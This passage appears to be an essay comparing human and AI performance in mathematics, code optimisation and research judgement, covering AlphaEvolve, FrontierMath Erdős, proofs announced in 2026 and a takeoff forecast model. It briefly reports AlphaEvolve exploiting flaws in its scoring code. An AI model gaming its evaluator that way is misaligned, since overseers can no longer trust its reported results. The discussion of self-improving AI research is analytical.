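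We don't know the best possible score, because nobody knows how predictable web text is. On a related collection of text, a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters scored 48%, one with 1.3 billion scored 55%, and the related GPT-J, with 6 billion, scored 58%. The shrinking gains suggest a ceiling well below 100%, but three models are too few to say where it is.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly in graphics, physics simulations and AI. The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. He multiplied sums of entries, such as (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), then added and subtracted the products to get the four entries of the answer.

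Strassen's method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, but it needs more additions. The saving compounds for larger matrices because the entries can themselves be matrices. You can cut each large matrix into four blocks, apply the seven-product formula to them, and multiply the blocks the same way. For two 4×4 matrices, this takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. The extra additions matter less as the matrices grow, because adding two n × n matrices takes only n² steps. The total number of steps then grows as n^2.807 instead of n³.

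For more than fifty years, the best publicly known general method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices used 49 multiplications. In 2022 a DeepMind system called AlphaTensor found a method that used 47, but it works only in a special arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In May 2025 DeepMind announced that another system, AlphaEvolve, had found a method that uses 48 and works for complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. It is not entirely clear whether this method was the first of its kind. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, mention an earlier announcement of a similar result, and *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) lists algorithms by Igor Kaporin that also rely on complex numbers.

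(If the entries are ordinary numbers, so that a × b = b × a, 46 multiplications have been enough since 1970. That method doesn't work on blocks, because the order matters when multiplying matrices, so nobody can use it repeatedly on larger and larger ones.)

Complex arithmetic is slower than ordinary arithmetic, so mathematicians wanted a method that avoided it. Dumas and colleagues found one the month after DeepMind's announcement. Multiplying the matrices by other matrices that later cancel out changes a method's coefficients but not its number of products, and they found a way to do this that turned all of AlphaEvolve's complex coefficients into fractions. A catalogue at the University of Lille now lists the result as the best known, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a version with smaller rounding errors.

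The practical gain so far is tiny. For matrices with 1,024 rows, using 48 products at each of the five levels saves about 10% of the multiplications, but the new method needs many more additions. Dumas and colleagues put their fastest version at about 7n^2.7925 steps for matrices with n rows, compared with roughly 5n^2.807 for the best versions of Strassen's method. Theirs takes fewer steps only when the matrices have more than about six billion rows.

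We also know some limits on how much better anyone could do. Grochow and Moore (2016), in *Matrix multiplication algorithms from group orbits*, list the proved bounds for methods that work on blocks:

| Size | Best method known in 2016 | No method can use fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3×3 | 23 | 19 |
| 4×4 | 49 | 34 |

Other mathematicians proved within two years that Strassen's answer for 2×2 matrices was optimal. For 4×4 matrices, at least one and at most 15 multiplications can be cut from the human record of 49. AlphaEvolve's result shows that one can be cut, but not whether any of the other 14 can be.

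### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

One improved record could be a fluke, and people remember records better than failures, so it is more useful to test one system on a long list of problems and report every result. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve this way on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Most of the problems asked for an object that makes some number as large or as small as possible.

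AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, a fixed piece of code scores the results, and the best go into the next round. For most of these problems, each program was a search method that had a limited time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, rather than a program that built the object directly. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

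According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result in 23 of 67 problems, matched it in 36, and fell short in the other eight. So people had left room for improvement on at least a third of the problems. For some of the 36 ties, mathematicians had already proved that the known result was the best possible. For others, there may be a better result that neither people nor AlphaEvolve found.

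One example of the size of the improvements is a problem about adding two numbers drawn independently from the same distribution between −1/4 and 1/4. The goal is to choose the distribution that makes the highest peak in the distribution of the sum as low as possible. A flat distribution gives a peak of 2. A certain curved one gives π/2, or about 1.571, which was once thought to be the best possible. Mathematicians later got the peak down to 1.50992 by numerical search and proved that it can't go below 1.28. AlphaEvolve's first published result was 1.5053, which closed about 2% of the gap between the previous record and the proved bound. Georgiev and colleagues found that they could beat the old record with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap language model.

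Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could probably have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team needed a day or two for each and often knew little about the field. As with ReLU, the improvements were within reach but nobody had spent the time to find them. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas but probably the wrong tool when progress needs a deep new idea.

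AlphaEvolve also almost always did much better with advice from an expert in the field. On one problem, the team wanted the smallest possible set of points in a q × q grid that, for every point in the grid, contains almost all of some line through that point. The best known sets leave out about q^1.5 points. AlphaEvolve's first sets left out only about q log q, which for a grid of 10,201 × 10,201 is roughly a tenth as many, ignoring constant factors. The team then told it that a set leaving out about q^1.5 points existed, without explaining how to build one, and it soon found several. Mathematicians working on an open problem don't have that information. AlphaEvolve also sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring code, so the team had to check its results carefully.

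Google DeepMind (2026) reported further records in May, including some for Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before it has to contain certain patterns. A computer can quickly score an answer to any of these problems, but open problems that need a proof are a harder test.

### Where people do well

People come closest to the best possible result on tasks that are old in evolutionary terms, such as combining sight and touch, or that a few experts practise for decades with clear feedback, such as checkers. They also do well when the whole problem is small enough for one person to understand, like the 2×2 matrices, or when they can see its structure, as when drawing a short route on a map. They do worst on tasks that need a long exact calculation or a huge memory, or that nobody has practised.

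But each of these patterns has exceptions. People get a great deal of practice at reading and still do it inefficiently, and Browne struggled with only four pieces on the board. Go professionals had centuries of experience to draw on and still taught some bad openings. Practice seems to bring people close to the best play their community knows, which may not be the best play possible. Research resembles Go before 2016, because researchers also learn mainly from each other and seldom find out how good their work could have been.

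| Task | Human result | Best known result | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Tinsley: three tournament losses in about 40 years | A program that never loses | A draw with perfect play |
| Queen against rook in chess | Browne: no win within 50 moves, then a win on the 50th | Win in 31 moves | 31 moves |
| Chess, full game | Carlsen: peak rating of 2882 | Komodo: 3358 in 2016; programs are stronger now | None |
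| Go, full board | Ke Jie: lost with a two-stone handicap | Programs that can give top players about two stones | None |
| Combining sight and touch | Close to the ideal observer | Same as the bound | The ideal observer's error |
| Guessing the next token | 29% correct | GPT-3: 56%; later models are probably better | None |
| Multiplying 4×4 matrices | 49 multiplications | 48 | At least 34 |
| Lowest peak for a sum of two numbers | 1.50992 | 1.5053 in May 2025; slightly lower since | At least 1.28 |

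## What AI results in mathematics, programming and research show

An AI system that solves problems whose answers people already know may have caught up with those people, but it hasn't shown that they missed anything. Evidence that human research falls short of what is computationally possible has to come from solutions to open problems, or from results that beat the best human ones. This evidence is stronger if able people had tried hard, if the system's computing budget is public, and if someone outside the company that built the system has checked the answer.

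Even then, the AI may not have reasoned better than people do. It may have worked faster, run as thousands of copies, or worked on a problem that nobody had looked at for years. These factors matter to forecasters, but only a better method that uses the same amount of computation counts against Skalse's suggestion that the brain is near-optimal.

### Problems with known answers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics questions, each with a definite answer that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of the original 50. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

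The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some right answers may have been counted as wrong in 2025. Those errors can't explain most of the rise, though, because a system that solved every error-free problem would have scored far above 5%.

Every Tier 4 problem's author knew its answer, so even a perfect score shows only that one system can match many specialists, each in their own field. An earlier Epoch AI contest suggests how hard it is for people to do this. Eight teams, made up of about forty strong mathematics students and specialists, had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions from the main part of FrontierMath. The average team solved 19% of the questions, and the teams combined solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, solved 22%, all of which at least one team had also solved.

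The teams had less than 12 minutes per question. Those who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite one, so more time would probably have raised their scores. No team had a specialist in all four advanced subjects. The contest therefore measured speed and breadth, where AI has a large advantage, as well as reasoning.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom catalogues them on a website, where 652 of 1,217 were still open in August 2026. Some are obscure and turn out to be easy once anyone tries them. For a fairer test, Bloom picked 68 conjectures he considered both important and difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

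An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each system got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access. Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and its total rose to five:

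| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1: sets of numbers whose selections all have different totals | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| No. 74: infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| No. 126: prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| No. 548: trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571: graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

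Conjecture 1, which Erdős made in 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The powers of two have this property. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 give sixteen different totals. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest member was about 0.22 × 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like if n is large enough.

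The successful runs were cheap, but Epoch spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, or about $44,000 per solution. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concluded that AI breakthroughs on such problems were "real but still fairly uncommon".

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page lists 17 of the 68 conjectures on Bloom's list as solved by 29 October, a quarter of the total within about two months. OpenAI published proofs of many of them in a single release. The count includes solutions by anyone at any cost, so it isn't a score on the same test.

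The Lean requirement also makes the test harder than finding a proof alone. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another famous Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The ordinary written proof took 18 pages. Epoch AI says the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the written proof could cite. A system could therefore find a correct argument and still run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

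### What the companies have announced

Epoch fixed its list of problems in advance and reported the failures, which AI companies usually don't do. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and that outsiders often don't know what an answer cost or how much people helped.

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* reports that mathematicians had made no progress on any of them for at least a decade. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* gives an estimated cost of $2,000 for all ten solutions. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success, and had not disclosed how many it tried or what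 those attempts cost.

Epoch's figures show how misleading that omission can be. If Epoch had reported only the cheapest successful run for each of its five solutions, its reported cost would have been $1,586, less than a hundredth of what it spent.

OpenAI published Lean proofs of the ten results. A computer can confirm that such a proof is valid, but SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Checking proofs in Lean also would not have revealed an embarrassing mistake the company made earlier, in October 2025, when one of its vice presidents claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom didn't know about. The search was useful, much like Swanson's in the medical literature, but it produced no new mathematics.

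In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The company warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Referees are unlikely to have read all the manuscripts in two months, so the results without Lean proofs are best treated as unverified claims for now.

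OpenAI's best-known result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force drives it. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains that this case is one of the versions of the problem the Clay Mathematics Institute allows for its $1 million prize.

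Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) presented the problem as solved. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) also believed the 166-page proof was correct, but had learned very little from it. The proof has a Lean version, but the Clay Institute has not accepted it. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

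On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University made the stronger claim that a Navier–Stokes flow can break down with no external force. Their 79-page paper depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside the team had checked the proof.

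Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced the same day, is better supported. It is 17 million lines of Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library and other Lean specialists confirmed the next day that every file compiles, that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, and that the proof makes no unproved assumptions. One of the Hindustan Times articles says nobody outside the team had reported checking the formal statement, but the account of the specialists' joint statement is more specific. James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof. Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all of it.

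### How much of this is better method

The Navier–Stokes proof is impressive, but we can learn little about method from it because OpenAI used so much computation. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of its model for 88 hours. The copies produced roughly 130 billion tokens of text. A person speaking 150 words a minute would need over 5,000 working years to say that much.

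People were also getting close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone had agreed it would be the next of the Clay Institute's problems to be solved. OpenAI started work only after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem. Such a rumour helps because it suggests that a solution exists. AlphaEvolve had likewise done better when its users told it that a better construction was possible.

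The Riemann hypothesis may turn out to be a similar case. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared parts of a proof with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Understanding AI reports that those mathematicians are still working through his 900-page draft, which he wrote without AI. If it is correct, Masullo proved the hypothesis at about the same time as Alpöge, who worked with Claude. Claude's contribution would then have been speed, since Alpöge needed only about six weeks.

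Some of the other results depended more on someone trying the problem. One of Astra's ten proofs in August showed that nonsofic groups exist, meaning that some infinite groups can't be approximated by shuffling finite sets. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes an observer who noted that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved the same thing in ordinary chats. Those systems could apparently have done it earlier, but nobody had asked them to, or at least not persistently enough. People may also have missed problems they could solve because nobody tried persistently enough.

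Conjecture 1 is better evidence of a difference in method, because it was old and well known and the answer cost so little. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, $405 would buy 4,050 kilowatt-hours of electricity, enough to run a 20-watt brain for about 23 years. The successful run must have used much less than that, since the price also covers chips, staff and profit. Mathematicians have probably spent more than 23 years of thought on the problem since 1931, so the run probably used less energy than their brains did.

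The comparison leaves out the energy used to train Astra. It also starts from a problem that Astra happened to solve, out of 68 that it tried. Both choices make Astra look better, and nobody has enough data to correct for them.

Mathematicians may have missed the arguments against conjectures 1 and 74 partly because they were trying to prove the conjectures. The argument against conjecture 74 is elementary, and the one against conjecture 1 uses linear algebra. Erdős believed conjecture 1 was true, and he and two colleagues expected the opposite of what Astra proved about conjecture 74. Someone who trusts a conjecture will spend most of their effort trying to prove it. Go professionals made the same kind of mistake when they taught each other bad openings. Doubting a conjecture takes no extra computation, so missing the arguments for this reason would be a real fault in how mathematicians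 search.

Quanta Magazine describes another promising case, in which an AI solved a problem using a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it before. Within days, related techniques had led to solutions to other important problems. Part of the AI's advantage comes from training on papers from every field, but it also takes judgement to choose the right connection from a huge number of useless ones.

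There is clearer evidence that AI methods have improved on earlier ones. Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, so its success wasn't luck, while four other systems failed on both with the same $300 budget. We can't run the equivalent test on people because their thinking isn't priced by the token.

### Making code faster

Programming offers a more exact measure, because anyone can time two programs on the same machine. Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. The company says a skilled person takes four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, and that in April 2026 one of its models made it about 52 times as fast.

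If those figures are right, the person's program still ran about 13 times slower than one that does the same job, so it was far from the limit for that task on that hardware. But the person stopped after a day at most, and a model can test far more changes in a day than a person can. The result therefore gives a minimum for how much faster the person's finished code could run, but not for how much better anyone could search for faster code in the same number of steps. Anthropic also chose the task, supplied the human figure and tested its own model.

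People can go well beyond a fourfold speed-up on similar tasks, given more time. In a public contest started by the researcher Keller Jordan in 2024, volunteers competed to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight GPUs. The starting code took 45 minutes, and by January 2025 they had reduced this to under three, a 15-fold improvement. The contest allowed changes to the training method as well as the code, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's task, but it shows how much a human result depends on the number of people and the time they have.

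In *RE-Bench* (2024), Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR gave human experts and AI agents the same seven research-engineering tasks under different time limits. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. However, on a task that involved speeding up GPU code, one agent wrote faster code than any of the experts. Today's agents would surely do better overall, but a two-hour comparison alone would have greatly understated human ability.

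GSO-Bench, an independent benchmark, tests only how well AI agents make code faster. Manish Shetty and colleagues (2025) built it from 102 cases in which expert developers had sped up real software. An agent passes a case if it achieves at least 95% of the expert's speed-up. At the benchmark's release in May 2025, the leading agents passed fewer than 5% of the cases. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* names GSO-Bench and FrontierMath as two of the hardest benchmarks for AI.

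Even a perfect pass rate on GSO-Bench would show only that AI had roughly matched the experts. To measure the room for improvement beyond the experts' work, the benchmark would have to report how much an agent improved on the expert's version and how many attempts it needed.

### Doing and judging research

A researcher also has to decide what to work on. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures solving problems, not finding them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it.

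In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on something closer to a whole research project. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. These results suggest that the agents' weakness lay outside the engineering, but the study covered only two projects, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way.

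Research taste is skill at choosing research ideas and experiments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested one part of it by asking AI models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals would be preferred by experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about.

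Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time when it could reason at length and 48% when it reasoned only briefly. With 92 pairs, guessing would typically agree within about five points of 50% of the time, so Fable 5's better result was only narrowly above chance. All the other models were within the range that guessing could produce.

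The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. This may be easy to correct. When Baig and colleagues hid that question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

The researchers' 77% measures only agreement, because none of these proposals has a known outcome. If the whole field shared a mistaken belief, researchers would agree and still be wrong, and a model with better judgement would lose points for disagreeing with them. TASTE can therefore show that a model lacks researchers' judgement, but not how good the researchers' judgement is.

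The discarded data suggest that researchers' judgement of proposals may not be very good. Before the discussions, when judgements at every level of confidence were counted, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. In 17% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed, one of the researchers had misread the proposal. People could avoid that by reading more carefully, so there is some room for improvement. In another 23%, researchers held different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Those disagreements may be impossible to settle without running the experiment.

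### Extrapolating research taste

Forecasts of self-improving AI depend heavily on how far research taste can exceed the best human level. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treats this question in the most detail. The model assumes that better coding will speed up AI research only until computing power for experiments runs short. After that, most further gains have to come from better research taste, which means choosing better experiments and learning more from each.

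In the model, the median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7 and so gets 3.7 times as much value from the same experiments. Each further three standard deviations multiplies taste by 3.7 again. Someone nine standard deviations above the median would have a taste of about 50 (3.7³), but fewer than one person in 10^18 would be that far above the median if taste followed a normal curve.

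AI gets that far in many of the forecasters' simulations. One of their milestones, a "superintelligent AI researcher", is twice as far above a company's best researcher as that researcher is above the median. If the best researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, the milestone is again about nine standard deviations above the median.

Taste could then drive self-improvement without extra chips. In the model, the efficiency of AI software, S, grows at the rate S^(1−β) × R, where β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better, and R is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments. If the chips and the rate of experiments stay fixed, and taste doubles m times whenever S doubles, then taste is proportional to S^m, and the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β).

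If m is greater than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity. If m is smaller, progress slows down. For example, by the time software is 100 times as efficient, the growth rate is a tenth of its original value if m is 0.5 below β, and ten times its original value if m is 0.5 above β. The settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, give a 38% chance of a taste-only singularity.

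The evidence for these numbers is thin. The forecasters say that only some of their settings are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They used a survey of 12 people to check whether taste grows by a constant factor per standard deviation. The answers suggested that the factor is about the same between the 90th percentile and the top as it is between the median and the top. This is weak support for the curve within the human range, and it doesn't test the curve at nine standard deviations above the median, because none of the respondents has met a researcher that good.

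The model gives taste a maximum, so taste rises at close to the constant rate near the human range and more slowly further up. The position of that maximum is an assumption. If human taste is already close to the best possible, the curve should flatten soon after the top human researcher, and m would fall below β however large the early gains were. If the maximum is far away, software could keep improving for much longer on the same chips. The survey can't show which case is true, and TASTE can't either, because its highest possible score is perfect agreement with people.
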